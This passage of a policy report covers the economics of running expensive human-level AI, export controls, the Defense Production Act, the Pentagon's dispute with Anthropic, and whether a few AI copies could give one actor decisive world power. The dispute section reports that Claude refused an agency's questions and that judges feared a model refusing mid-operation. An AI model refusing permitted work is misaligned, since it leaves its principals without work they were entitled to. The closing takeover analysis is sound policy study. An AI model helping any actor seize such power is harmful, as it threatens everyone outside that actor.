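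Developers can pass some of this cost on to customers if their models are clearly better. TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue* gives figures from Vercel, which runs a service that software companies use to buy access to many models. In July, Anthropic received 65.1% of the spending on this service for 30% of the tokens, so its average price per token was more than four times that of its competitors. Vercel's customers may not be typical, but they paid this premium even though the same service offered cheaper models.

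Large firms with valuable problems could profit from AI that costs more than a human worker. How much of that profit they keep depends on competition between developers. The drug companies in the earlier auction paid $18,000 for hours they valued at $25,000. A single seller that knew what each buyer would pay could charge them almost the full $25,000.

Smaller firms would mostly wait for prices to fall or buy software that uses the system sparingly. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, warns that licence terms can limit these firms' profits, and that leaving a supplier may be expensive once a firm has adapted its data and staff to it.

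Start-ups that need their own chips face a harder choice. Instinct, which makes a popular AI assistant, recently raised $1 billion, but its chief executive has struggled to decide whether to buy enough compute for 100 million users who may never come, according to Hindustan Times. The company could go bankrupt if it buys too much, or stop growing if it buys too little. Some investors have responded by reserving chips for the companies they fund, which makes access depend on having the right investor.

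Households would gain through cheaper goods, better medicines and any shares they own. Marciniak points out that companies with market power may keep more of the savings from AI as profit, which could delay lower prices. New data centres can also push up electricity bills, so households might pay some of the costs before they see the gains.

### Do high running costs favour large companies?

The usual argument that AI will become concentrated starts from its fixed costs. Companies that can finance large projects, or reserve chips years ahead, build better models. Those models attract customers, whose payments finance the next generation. Marciniak calls this a cumulative advantage. Cloud providers now reinforce it by demanding long contracts and large deposits.

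Ord argues that inference scaling could weaken part of the advantage large AI firms have. Language models have resembled software, with a high development cost and a low cost for each additional customer, which favors firms with many customers. If each use becomes expensive, a large customer base does less to lower the average cost.

A developer that spends F on training and sells q tasks, each with a running cost of c, has an average cost per task of

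F/q + c

Suppose two developers each spend $1 billion on training. If the large one sells a billion tasks and the small one sells 100 million, training costs the large one $1 per task and the small one $10.

| Running cost per task | Large developer's average cost | Small developer's average cost | Small developer's disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 for both | $2 | $11 | 450% |
| $100 for both | $101 | $110 | 9% |
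| $100 for the large, $125 for the small | $101 | $135 | 34% |

When running costs rise from $1 to $100, the small developer's disadvantage almost disappears. The developer might need a particular strength to compete, such as better knowledge of law or medicine, but it would no longer need a billion sales.

In the last row, the small developer pays 25% more for chips. This is realistic, since small customers of SpaceX recently paid 25% to 50% more than Anthropic and Google did. A discount on chips is far more valuable when running costs are high, and the largest buyers are best placed to get one.

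A large developer gains less from serving many people at once. In Epoch AI's estimate of token output, sharing a rack among more than about 130 users brought no further savings for medium-length requests. A single copy of the AI that needed 100 parallel streams would come close to that number on its own.

A bigger obstacle for newcomers is the cost of buying chips at today's prices. Matsuoka compares the cost of moving a petabyte of data through a chip's memory, the usual bottleneck in generating text. The formula is

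cost per petabyte = (purchase cost per hour + electricity + operations) ÷ petabytes moved per hour

A company that buys Nvidia's newest chips in 2026 pays about 17.4 cents per petabyte. The owner of a paid-off H100 pays 5.4 cents because it no longer has to cover the purchase cost, so the buyer of new chips pays 3.2 times as much. Matsuoka expects the gap to narrow to 1.9 times in 2027, then widen to at least three times again as the next set of chips is paid off.

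Owning old chips might not give established companies an advantage with the first human-level system. Old chips have less memory than new ones, so a copy of GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, needs about ten H100s but only three of the newest chips. A larger model could be impractical to run on old chips, and then even established companies would have to buy new ones.

Ord's argument holds for competition between developers that pay similar prices for chips, but it doesn't apply to the companies that own the chips. High running costs could let dozens of developers sell human-level services while most of them rent chips from the same five cloud owners. Marciniak observes that customers can have many products to choose from even when a few companies control the infrastructure.

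Recent growth has also favoured the largest developers. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's tripled. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of working AI capacity at the end of that year. If they started at 20% and kept growing a third faster than everyone else, they would have about 80% within five years. Epoch AI calls this calculation naive. The two companies may also have grown for reasons unrelated to running costs, such as better products. But so far the shift towards inference has not obviously helped small developers.

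### Could poorer developers catch up?

Large budgets may buy less of an advantage over time. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, imagine a small developer that always spends $1,000 on training a model, and a leader that starts at $1,000 but spends about 3.6 times more each year. They compare the two models by their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The gap in loss after t years is

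gap = A[(ah)ᵗC₀]^(−α) − A[(ahg)ᵗC₀]^(−α)

C₀ is the compute that $1,000 buys at the start. Better algorithms multiply its effect by a = 2.8 each year, and better hardware by h = 1.4. The leader's compute also grows with its budget, by a factor of g = 3.57. The constants A = 1,070 and α = 0.155 come from earlier research on how loss falls as compute grows. Because α is small, ten times the compute removes only about 30% of the reducible loss.

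With these values, the equation gives the following gaps.

| Years since equal budgets | Leader's training budget | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,570 | 0.12 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.03 |

The gap between the leader and the small developer is widest after 3.3 years. By year ten, the leader spends about 340,000 times as much as the small developer, but its lead is less than half what it was at the peak. The lead shrinks because the leader has little loss left to remove, while better algorithms and hardware cut the small developer's remaining loss by about 19% a year.

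The small developer catches up only because, in the equation, it has the same algorithms and hardware as the leader. If it had access to neither, the gap would grow towards 0.85. The paper's main result would therefore be weaker if companies kept their methods secret or governments blocked chip sales.

The equation also depends on two assumptions, that the models learn from a fixed body of human text and that lower loss makes them more useful. The second is weakest for long or competitive work. Gundlach and colleagues show that the leader's advantage lasts longer when a task requires several correct answers in a row, as most jobs do. They also accept that a small difference in skill can decide who wins a contest, so a trading firm might still pay a lot for a slightly better model.

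A separate equation covers users who want to run a model instead of training one. It assumes that each user has a fixed budget of one cent per million tokens and that running costs fall ninefold a year, so the user can run a model nine times larger every year. Developers normally train a model nine times larger on nine times as much data, which takes 81 times the training compute. The best model a user can run therefore improves much faster than the frontier and soon catches up.

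This part of the argument fails under inference scaling, because a fixed budget per token no longer fixes the budget per task. If tokens become nine times cheaper but the best systems use ten times as many on each task, the user's bill goes up. The cost of running record-setting models has been rising. When Gundlach and colleagues held that cost fixed in their later study of prices, scores on difficult science questions improved only about half as fast. The slowdown was much smaller for mathematics and software repair.

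If extra inference works like extra training, the leader will also get less from each additional dollar it spends on inference. But reasoning models learn partly from feedback on their own attempts, so they can acquire skills that were not in the human-written text they were trained on. Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain whether their model applies to such systems.

The paper's evidence from real models is mixed. The best models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had closed much of the gap with the overall leaders on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. When models were grouped by size instead, the gap seemed to stay constant or grow. Neither comparison accounts for how many tokens a model uses per answer.

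Poorer developers can probably reach any fixed level of ability, including human-level work, but only after the leaders have begun to profit from it. Gundlach and colleagues warn that small groups could gain power and influence in the meantime.

### Owning, hosting and renting chips

A country can own AI chips, host them or have a contract to use them, and each brings different benefits. Suppose an American company puts its chips in a Malaysian data centre and rents them to a Japanese drug company. Malaysia gets construction work, taxes and electricity sales. The American company gets the rent and chooses who rents them next. The drug company can use the chips until its contract ends. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that maps of computing power may not show who uses it, since many customers use machines remotely through the cloud.

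The United States leads in both the location and ownership of AI computing power. Since 2022, 72% of the world total has ended up there and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The five American cloud owners hold 71% of the world total, wherever their chips are, while Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5%. That last figure excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, but the range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

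These figures imply that China has the equivalent of about 2 million H100s and the United States about 14 million. In the earlier calculation, a developer with 0.8 million could run 1,700 copies at 10,000 streams each. At the same rate, China's chips could run about 4,000 copies and America's about 30,000. If a copy needed only 100 streams, both numbers would be a hundred times higher. The United States would still have about seven times as many copies as China, but China would have enough for hundreds of thousands of jobs instead of a few thousand.

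### How export controls limit China's copies

American export controls restrict sales of advanced chips to China and, with allied controls, sales of the equipment needed to make them. CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank, reports that the controls have limited SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, to older technology. CFR calculated that Huawei would produce only 2% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2027, even if it made four million chips that year. CFR wants to keep the controls, but Epoch AI's estimate is similar. It expects Huawei's output to be less than 4% of Nvidia's in 2026.

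Memory is a particular problem for Huawei. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Huawei will have about an eleventh as much usable high-speed memory as Nvidia, and that each gigabyte will support about a ninth as much computing. Together, these shortfalls would limit Huawei to producing about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia. Smuggling in ten times as much memory as China makes would raise this to only about 11%.

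Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, enough to run about 170 of the 10,000-stream copies. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* describes an unconfirmed transcript in which the founder of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, said the company had been allotted about 16,000 Huawei chips. He reportedly said they were equivalent to 4,000 Nvidia chips, which could run about 20 such copies.

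These numbers may overstate China's position, because they compare the chips' calculation speed but not their memory speed. Nvidia's B200 has almost twice the memory speed of Huawei's Ascend 910C, according to Epoch AI. China has been closing this gap, with memory speeds improving about 24% a year since 2017.

The United States loosened its export controls in January 2026, when a new rule allowed companies to apply for licences to sell H200 chips to China. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could permit up to a million chips, which would increase China's computing power by about half. The H200 also moves data over 40% faster than the H100, so it is better for running models than you would expect from its calculating speed. Other rules have become stricter, including the ban on Chinese companies renting advanced chips in South-East Asia.

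High running costs could make export controls either more or less effective. Ord expects them to be less effective at stopping the spread of AI, because developers can divide inference between many small data centres, which are harder for governments to monitor than one large training site. This matters most for those who need only a few copies. A country that wants copies in millions of offices and factories would need many chips wherever it put them, so the controls would limit it more than if each copy were cheap to run.

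A shortage of chips would slow China's economic gains but not prevent them, because even a few thousand copies of a human-level AI could design better chips or run a valuable research programme. The six leading Chinese firms together currently take in about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI, though lower prices and weaker demand for paid software may explain some of the gap.

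### Countries that have to rent

Most countries own few advanced chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that in 2031 Europe will have about 5% of the world's AI computing power, China about 15%, and all other countries except the United States about 11%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* notes that Britain, Germany and Japan used to be supercomputing powers but now have only marginal shares of AI supercomputing.

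A country can gain early even if its companies rent AI from abroad. If a German drug company pays $18,000 for an hour of AI work worth $25,000, Germany gains $7,000. The $18,000 goes to the developer and the owner of the chips, who are probably American. Germany's total gain therefore depends on how many of its companies have problems worth that much, and on whether several developers compete to serve them.

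Low-wage countries would benefit from using AI later, because it would cost more than their workers for longer. Until that changes, their lower wages could protect their exports. Countries that sell office work to richer ones might even gain customers at first, if employers learn to divide jobs between expensive AI and low-wage workers.

Hosting data centres can strain a country's electricity grid and would not by itself solve the problem of access. Marciniak reports that Ireland's energy regulator adopted new rules for connecting data centres because their demand was growing so fast, and that a shortage of grid capacity in London has been linked to delays in building homes. In return for hosting, a government could ask, for example, for a reserved share of chip time for its hospitals and universities.

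Even then, the owner would keep control of the chips, and they would remain partly subject to the law of the owner's country. Matsuoka points to the CLOUD Act, an American law that can compel US companies to hand over data they hold abroad. He concludes that a country that wants independence needs data centres owned and operated by its own companies. At 2026 prices, that country would pay about three times what the established cloud owners spend to run their older chips.

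## Can governments claim or reserve AI computing capacity?

A government can buy AI capacity, reserve it or build its own. If that isn't enough, it may be able to order companies to serve it first, direct how they use their chips, or seize the chips. Lawmakers wrote most of these legal powers before modern AI, with steel, aircraft or medical supplies in mind.

### Buying, reserving and owning capacity

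A rich government could outbid other customers. In the earlier auction, 1,700 copies sold for $18,000 an hour each. If a defence ministry had bid $50,000 an hour each for 200 of them, it would have taken them from the chip designers and still paid $18,000 an hour each.

Reserving capacity is cheaper if the government needs it only in a crisis. By the earlier estimate, running 200 of the 10,000-stream copies takes the equivalent of about 94,000 H100 chips. Renting that many all year at November's H200 rate of about $6.50 an hour would cost $5.4 billion, before the developer's fee. A cloud company might instead accept a standby payment of, say, $1 per chip-hour, or about $820 million a year, and in the meantime rent the chips to customers who agree to give them up at short notice. US airlines have a similar arrangement through the Civil Reserve Air Fleet. They promise aircraft for military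 emergencies and become eligible for government business in peacetime.

A government that owns its computers does not need to rent capacity to run AI. El Capitan, a supercomputer at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, has about 44,500 processors, each roughly as fast as an H100 at AI arithmetic. If the laboratory gave up all its other work, the machine could run about 95 copies of the human-level AI considered in this report. But the government would still need the developer's permission to use the weights, unless it had an open model or trained its own. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that the United States, its allies and companies train frontier models together. He argues that a joint project would be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than one run by big technology companies or a single state, but accepts that such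 institutions could take years or decades to build.

### How a rated order works

The main American law for putting government work first is the Defense Production Act of 1950. Title I lets the President require companies to accept contracts he considers necessary for national defence, and to perform them before other work. Military contracts routinely use the Commerce Department's rules for this, the Defense Priorities and Allocations System.

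An order under these rules, called a rated order, must include a priority rating, a signature, a statement that it is for national defence, and specific delivery dates ("as soon as possible" doesn't count). A DO rating puts the order ahead of all unrated work. A DX rating, for a few programmes of the highest national priority, puts it ahead of DO orders as well. The supplier normally has 15 working days to answer a DO order and 10 for a DX order.

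Acceptance is mandatory, and a supplier can't refuse because ordinary customers have already booked its capacity. If it still can't meet the date after delaying them, it must offer the earliest date it can. It must also turn down a DO order that would interfere with a rated order it has already accepted. Otherwise it may refuse mainly when

- the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale or payment;
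- it doesn't supply the item or perform the service; or
- it produces the item or service only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in two years.

Deliberate violations carry a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but a court can also order the company to comply.

Most of the Act expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it. A clause in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the date from 30 September. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the stopgap funding law became final in early September. Congress has let the Act lapse before, most recently in October and November 2025, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense.

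If the Defense Production Act lapsed, agencies could not issue new rated contracts. But according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, they could arguably still place rated orders under umbrella contracts that were already rated. A department that had signed such a contract with a developer could therefore still have its orders filled before other customers' orders.

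### A rated order for 200 copies

Suppose the Defense Department wants 200 copies for 30 days to find and repair weaknesses in military networks. The developer has sold all 1,700 of its copies at $18,000 an hour and rents its chips from a cloud company. Suppose also that the Act covers AI services, which is uncertain.

The department sends a DO-rated order with a start date. The developer already sells the same service to others, so it can't claim that the model is only for its own use. The developer has to displace customers only if it can't meet the date any other way. The rules don't specify which unrated customers should wait, so the developer would probably choose those whose dissatisfaction would harm its business least.

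The department pays the normal price, because the rules forbid suppliers to charge more for a rated order than for a comparable unrated one, but don't entitle the government to a discount. Running 200 copies for 720 hours at $18,000 per copy per hour costs about $2.6 billion. A rated order therefore secures the computing capacity but doesn't lower its price.

If the developer needs more chips to fill the order, it must pass the same rating on to the cloud company, which then has to put the developer ahead of customers whose orders are unrated. These customers could include a hospital or a rival developer that has no dealings with the military.

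If the developer takes all 200 copies from the drug companies, which gained $7,000 per copy per hour, the drug companies lose about $1 billion of expected benefit over the month (200 × $7,000 × 720). They probably can't recover it from the developer, because the Act protects companies from liability for damages caused by complying with an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. This protection does not expire with the rest of the Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025).

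Eastern Air Lines tested this protection in court after McDonnell Douglas delivered its jets late during the Vietnam War because military work came first. A jury awarded Eastern about $24.5 million, but a federal appeals court overturned the verdict in 1976 and held that even informal government requests for priority could excuse the delays.

Suing the government would be no easier. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a buyer lost a valuable steel contract when the government took the mill's whole output during the First World War. The Supreme Court ruled that the government owed the buyer no compensation.

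### What the courts haven't decided

**Does running a model count as a service under the Act?** The Act defines services to include any effort needed for the use of an industrial resource or a critical technology item, or for "other national defense programs and activities". Running a model for the military seems to fit that last phrase. A developer could reply that Congress meant services tied to physical production, such as repairs and transport, and that judges should not read a general phrase to cover a new industry. The government probably has the better argument, but no court has ruled on a rated order to run a model.

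The Biden administration used the Act to make AI developers report on their largest models, in an executive order that President Trump later revoked. The order relied on a separate power to collect information, so it shows little about whether officials can demand the models' output.

**Can a developer refuse an order for its best internal model?** The own-use exception appears to protect a model that has never had an outside customer. But a company that sold similar services in the past two years must accept rated orders up to the amount it sold. The government could argue that access to an older model is a similar service. The developer would answer that an older model can't do the same work, which is why the government wants the new one. The Commerce Department can also direct a company to accept an order it could otherwise reject. If the exception held, developers would have another reason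 to keep their best systems internal.

**Can the government make a developer drop its usage terms?** A developer may refuse a buyer who rejects its regular terms of sale. If every customer has to promise not to use a model for mass surveillance, that promise looks like a regular term. The government could argue that this exception covers only price, payment and delivery, and that a supplier can't use it to control military operations.

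Removing a contract clause also differs from changing the model. If training has taught a model to refuse certain tasks, an order for a version that accepts them would require the company to make a new product, and the company could say it doesn't supply that product. It might also argue that forced retraining violates its freedom of speech. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, likewise concludes that the answer depends on exactly what the government demands, and that the Act's ambiguities help both sides.

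### Allocation and seizure

Title I also lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities. Under the Commerce Department's rules, officials could tell a cloud company to set aside a tenth of its chips for future rated orders, forbid some uses of the chips, or cap how many each user may have. An allocation order could therefore cover a company's internal research, which a rated order might not. The rules allow allocation only when rated orders can't meet defence needs or would severely disrupt the economy for a long time.

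In April 2020, the US Federal Emergency Management Agency used allocation powers to stop exporters from shipping scarce masks and gloves abroad without its approval.

The Act also limits the President's power to ration a whole market. To control the general distribution of a material, the President must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that defence needs can't otherwise be met without significant disruption to the civilian market. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes this finding as a condition for using Title I at all, but the Act's wording requires it only for controls on general distribution. A plan to ration every advanced chip in the country would need the finding, but an order for 200 copies probably would not.

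Seizure is much harder to justify legally. The original Act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953. In 1952 the Supreme Court had stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorised it. A surviving clause in the conscription law lets the President take over a factory that refuses certain military orders, but it covers "articles or materials", and it is doubtful that AI output is either. The Constitution would also require the government to pay for any property it took.

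### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, tried to make the frontier developer Anthropic change its terms. The department had used Claude in military operations since 2024, according to the court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government rejected any restrictions, as Metz reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

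On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Rozenshtein reports that Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Hegseth instead declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, which let the department bar Claude from its contracts. Treating Claude as something the military had to remove contradicted the earlier threat, because a rated order under the Act would have treated it as something the military needed.

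Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled for the company in one of the cases. She found that the designation was unlawful and unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for its public statements, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence that persuaded the majority. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The majority thought it reasonable to worry that a model might refuse to cooperate during an operation,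 even if its developer meant no harm. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent.

The restrictions on military contracts remain in force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to hear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

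Neither ruling settles whether the government can force a developer to provide a model. But the appeals court's decision gives officials a way to punish a company whose terms they dislike. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* warns that agencies could use the same law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with the government's goals.

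This threat works best when the government has other suppliers. The Pentagon could give up Claude because several companies sold comparable models. If only one developer had a human-level system, barring that developer would deprive the military of the best AI available, so officials would have more reason to try a rated order.

### Emergency powers in the EU, Britain and China

Other governments also have emergency powers, but few of the laws deal with computing directly.

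| Place and law | When it applies | What it allows | Could it reach AI capacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: Chips Act (2023) | The EU declares a semiconductor crisis | Mandatory priority orders to certain European chip factories | It covers making chips, not running models |
| EU: Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act (2024) | The EU declares an emergency in the single market | Requests to give priority to crisis-relevant goods, which companies may decline | Doubtful, because AI output is a service |
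| France: Defence Code, as amended in 2023 | A present or foreseeable threat to essential national activities, among others | Requisition of people, goods and services | Probably |
| UK: Civil Contingencies Act (2004) | A threat of serious harm to people, the environment or national security | Temporary regulations, including seizure of property | Probably, if existing laws aren't enough |
| China: National Defence Mobilisation Law (2010) | The state orders mobilisation against a threat to its sovereignty, unity, territory or security | Requisition of civilian facilities, equipment and premises | Yes, for data centres and chips |
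| China: Emergency Response Law (revised 2024) | A disaster, epidemic or other public emergency | Requisition of equipment and facilities by county-level governments and above | Probably, for the duration of the emergency |

The EU has weaker powers than some of its members. Under the Chips Act, it can make a factory change its production schedule, but TSMC's plants for leading AI chips are mostly outside Europe. The French law looks more useful because it explicitly covers services.

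The British power is broad, but ministers can use it only when the need is urgent and their measures are proportionate. Regulations made under it lapse after 30 days unless ministers make new ones, or sooner if Parliament doesn't approve them within seven days. The government did not use the power even during the Covid-19 pandemic.

China's laws, as written, give the government the broadest powers. Its mobilisation law requires organisations and individuals to accept requisition, with compensation. Local governments can also act under the emergency law without a national mobilisation.

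None of these laws would help much with a model whose weights and chips are in the United States. A French minister could requisition a data centre near Paris, but an American developer might not keep its best model there. An American rated order, however, could displace the developer's French and British customers. Countries that rent their AI therefore risk losing access in an emergency.

### The White House Accord

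On 29 September, four days after Anthropic lost its appeal, Trump signed an accord on "super intelligence" with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the agreement is voluntary. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. None of these reserves capacity for the government or gives its orders priority. An auditor might still help officials learn what a developer has, which they would need to know before placing a useful order.

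In October, Trump put Jay Clayton, his national intelligence director, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026). An official in that position could coordinate demands for AI capacity, but the appointment doesn't expand the President's powers under the Act.

Congress is considering a bill that, according to the Congressional Research Service, would restrict priority orders to addressing a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A House committee approved the bill by 41 votes to none in April, but it had no Senate counterpart by August. The change may matter less than it seems, because presidents can declare national emergencies themselves.

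### Should the government go first?

A government with priority can act quickly when a delay would kill people. If an enemy attacked the software that runs hospitals and power stations, officials could put repair work ahead of trading firms that would pay more for the same copies. In the earlier auction, hospitals that wanted to secure their software bid $6,000 an hour and got no copies. The Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, so the government could order copies for the hospitals if it paid the difference.

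Priority also gives elected officials some control over companies that might otherwise decide alone who can use a powerful system. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), of a think tank aligned with Trump's movement, argues that a supplier the military depends on should not keep control over lawful military uses. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. His argument is a reasonable one for choosing a supplier whose terms suit the military, but a weaker one for compelling a supplier, because compulsion would remove the freedom to decline that he accepts.

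Priority orders harm the customers they displace, who have no say in the decision and may get no compensation. If human-level copies were scarce, even a small order could interrupt valuable research. Frequent orders would also make it risky to build a business on the most capable systems and give foreign customers another reason to look for a supplier outside the United States.

Presidents have already used the Defense Production Act for purposes well beyond war production. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, says administrations of both parties have used an ever wider definition of national defence to subsidise favoured industries. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes support for a pipeline that would carry natural gas from Pennsylvania to New York. Reuters' *Trump invokes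 Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* reports that Trump invoked the Act for those purposes on 22 October, less than two weeks before the midterm elections.

These cases involve the Act's financial incentives, which mostly cost taxpayers money. A priority order takes capacity from someone else, so political favouritism would do more direct harm. The favouritism would also be harder to detect if the government classified the purpose of the order.

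Government priority could also draw AI companies further into military work than their staff or customers want. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the appeals court's ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Other developers may conclude that they should accept military uses before officials threaten them. A government could then use hundreds of copies of an AI system in ways that pose larger dangers than other users' loss of access.

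Priority is easiest to justify for short, paid orders that respond to a specific emergency and that officials later disclose. Open-ended claims on capacity are much harder to defend, and courts may be slow to stop them. In April the Washington appeals court refused to suspend the designation while it heard Anthropic's case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges did not want to manage how the military obtained "vital AI technology during an active military conflict". The ruling came almost seven months after the designation. If human-level AI stayed expensive for only six months, a government could use an unlawful priority that entire time before a court ruled against it.

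## Could a few expensive human-level AIs give one actor decisive power?

Six months of unlawful priority would do lasting damage if a few hundred copies were enough to make a government impossible to challenge. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), called this a *decisive strategic advantage*. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace 2014), a chapter summary for an online reading group, defines it as technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination". Bostrom was writing about machines far more intelligent than people. A system that only matches a skilled person, and costs more than that person, would have to produce such an advantage in some other way.

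### A lead is not yet a decisive advantage

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years, from 1945 to 1949, but it did not take over the world. Readers of KatjaGrace's summary disagreed about whether it could have. One thought that early strikes on Soviet cities might have made it possible. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived the loss of much of its army, territory and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few more cities would not have defeated it.

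Whether an advantage is decisive also depends on what everyone else has. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology powerful enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that domination may be much harder than destruction, because the winner might have to be safe from every existing and future attack.

How much a lead in time is worth depends on how quickly capability is growing. If it doubles every D months, an actor that is L months ahead is ahead by a factor of

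2^(L/D)

By the earlier estimate, the number of copies at a fixed level of capability might grow tenfold a year, doubling about every 3.6 months. A project with a six-month lead could then run about 3 times as many copies as its rival. If capability instead doubled every month, the same lead would make the project 64 times as capable. Bostrom's argument relies on this faster kind of growth. According to KatjaGrace, he found that leading projects have historically been a few months to a few years ahead of the next, and argued that if progress were accelerating, a project only slightly behind could still be far inferior at the crucial moment.

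High running costs probably slow that acceleration, because when a copy costs more than a human worker, only the most valuable work earns enough to pay for more copies. The exception is AI research, where a few costly copies might find ways to make all the others cheaper to run.

### How much work 1,700 copies could do

A fleet's output can be written as a product:

labour = copies × speed × quality

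Speed is how fast a copy works compared with a person. Quality is how many hours of an ordinary specialist's work one hour of a copy's work would be worth if both worked at the same speed. Copies also work all 168 hours of the week, which is 4.2 times a 40-hour week.

A developer with a tenth of the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could run about 1,700 copies of a human-level AI if each copy needed 10,000 parallel streams. The table shows how many full-time staff that fleet, and a few variations on it, would be equivalent to.

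| Copies | Speed | Quality | Equivalent staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 | 0.1 | 1 | 710 |
| 1,700 | 1 | 0.5 | 3,600 |
| 1,700 | 1 | 1 | 7,100 |
| 1,700 | 10 | 1 | 71,000 |
| 1,700 | 10 | 3 | 210,000 |
| 170,000 | 1 | 1 | 710,000 |

Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, employs more than 15,000 people. The CIA had about 21,500 in 2013, according to a budget leaked to the *Washington Post*. If each copy works at human speed and quality, the fleet does about as much work as half of Los Alamos or a third of the CIA. This slightly understates the fleet's relative capacity, because the institutions' headcounts include guards, cleaners and accountants, whereas every copy could be a specialist.

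Speed makes the largest difference, and it is very uncertain. Ord cites an estimate by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI systems work at 10 to 100 times human speed, but adds that systems that rely on long reasoning for their intelligence may be slower than people. On a fixed stock of chips, the owner generally can't get more total work by speeding up each copy, because making copies ten times faster means running a tenth as many.

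Running fewer, faster copies might still be worthwhile when each step of a research problem depends on the last, because adding more slow copies doesn't help. If such a problem takes one person a year (2,080 working hours), a copy running around the clock would take 87 days at human speed and less than nine at ten times human speed.

The fleet's price is a stronger reason to doubt that it would be decisive. At $15,000 an hour each, 1,700 copies would cost about $223 billion a year. Hiring 7,100 people to do the same work at $120 an hour would cost about $1.8 billion. Even if the owner's real costs were a twentieth of the listed price, people would be far cheaper. A large state that wanted 7,100 more competent analysts could already have hired them. Copies that only do what people do therefore give such a state almost nothing new, so any decisive advantage has to come from something it can't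 get by hiring.

### Why a small number might be enough

A few expensive AIs might give one actor decisive power through exceptional ability. In his original essay, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord notes that an actor could apply perhaps 100,000 times the normal inference to a handful of important tasks and suddenly operate at the level of a new generation of model. His rule of thumb counts each tenfold increase in inference as 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training. A 100,000-fold increase is five tenfold steps, so it would be worth 3.5 tenfold steps of pre-training, or a factor of about 3,200. The gains may level off well before that point, but the developer needs only one result, such as a flaw in a rival's encryption, and could devote all its chips to finding it for a month.

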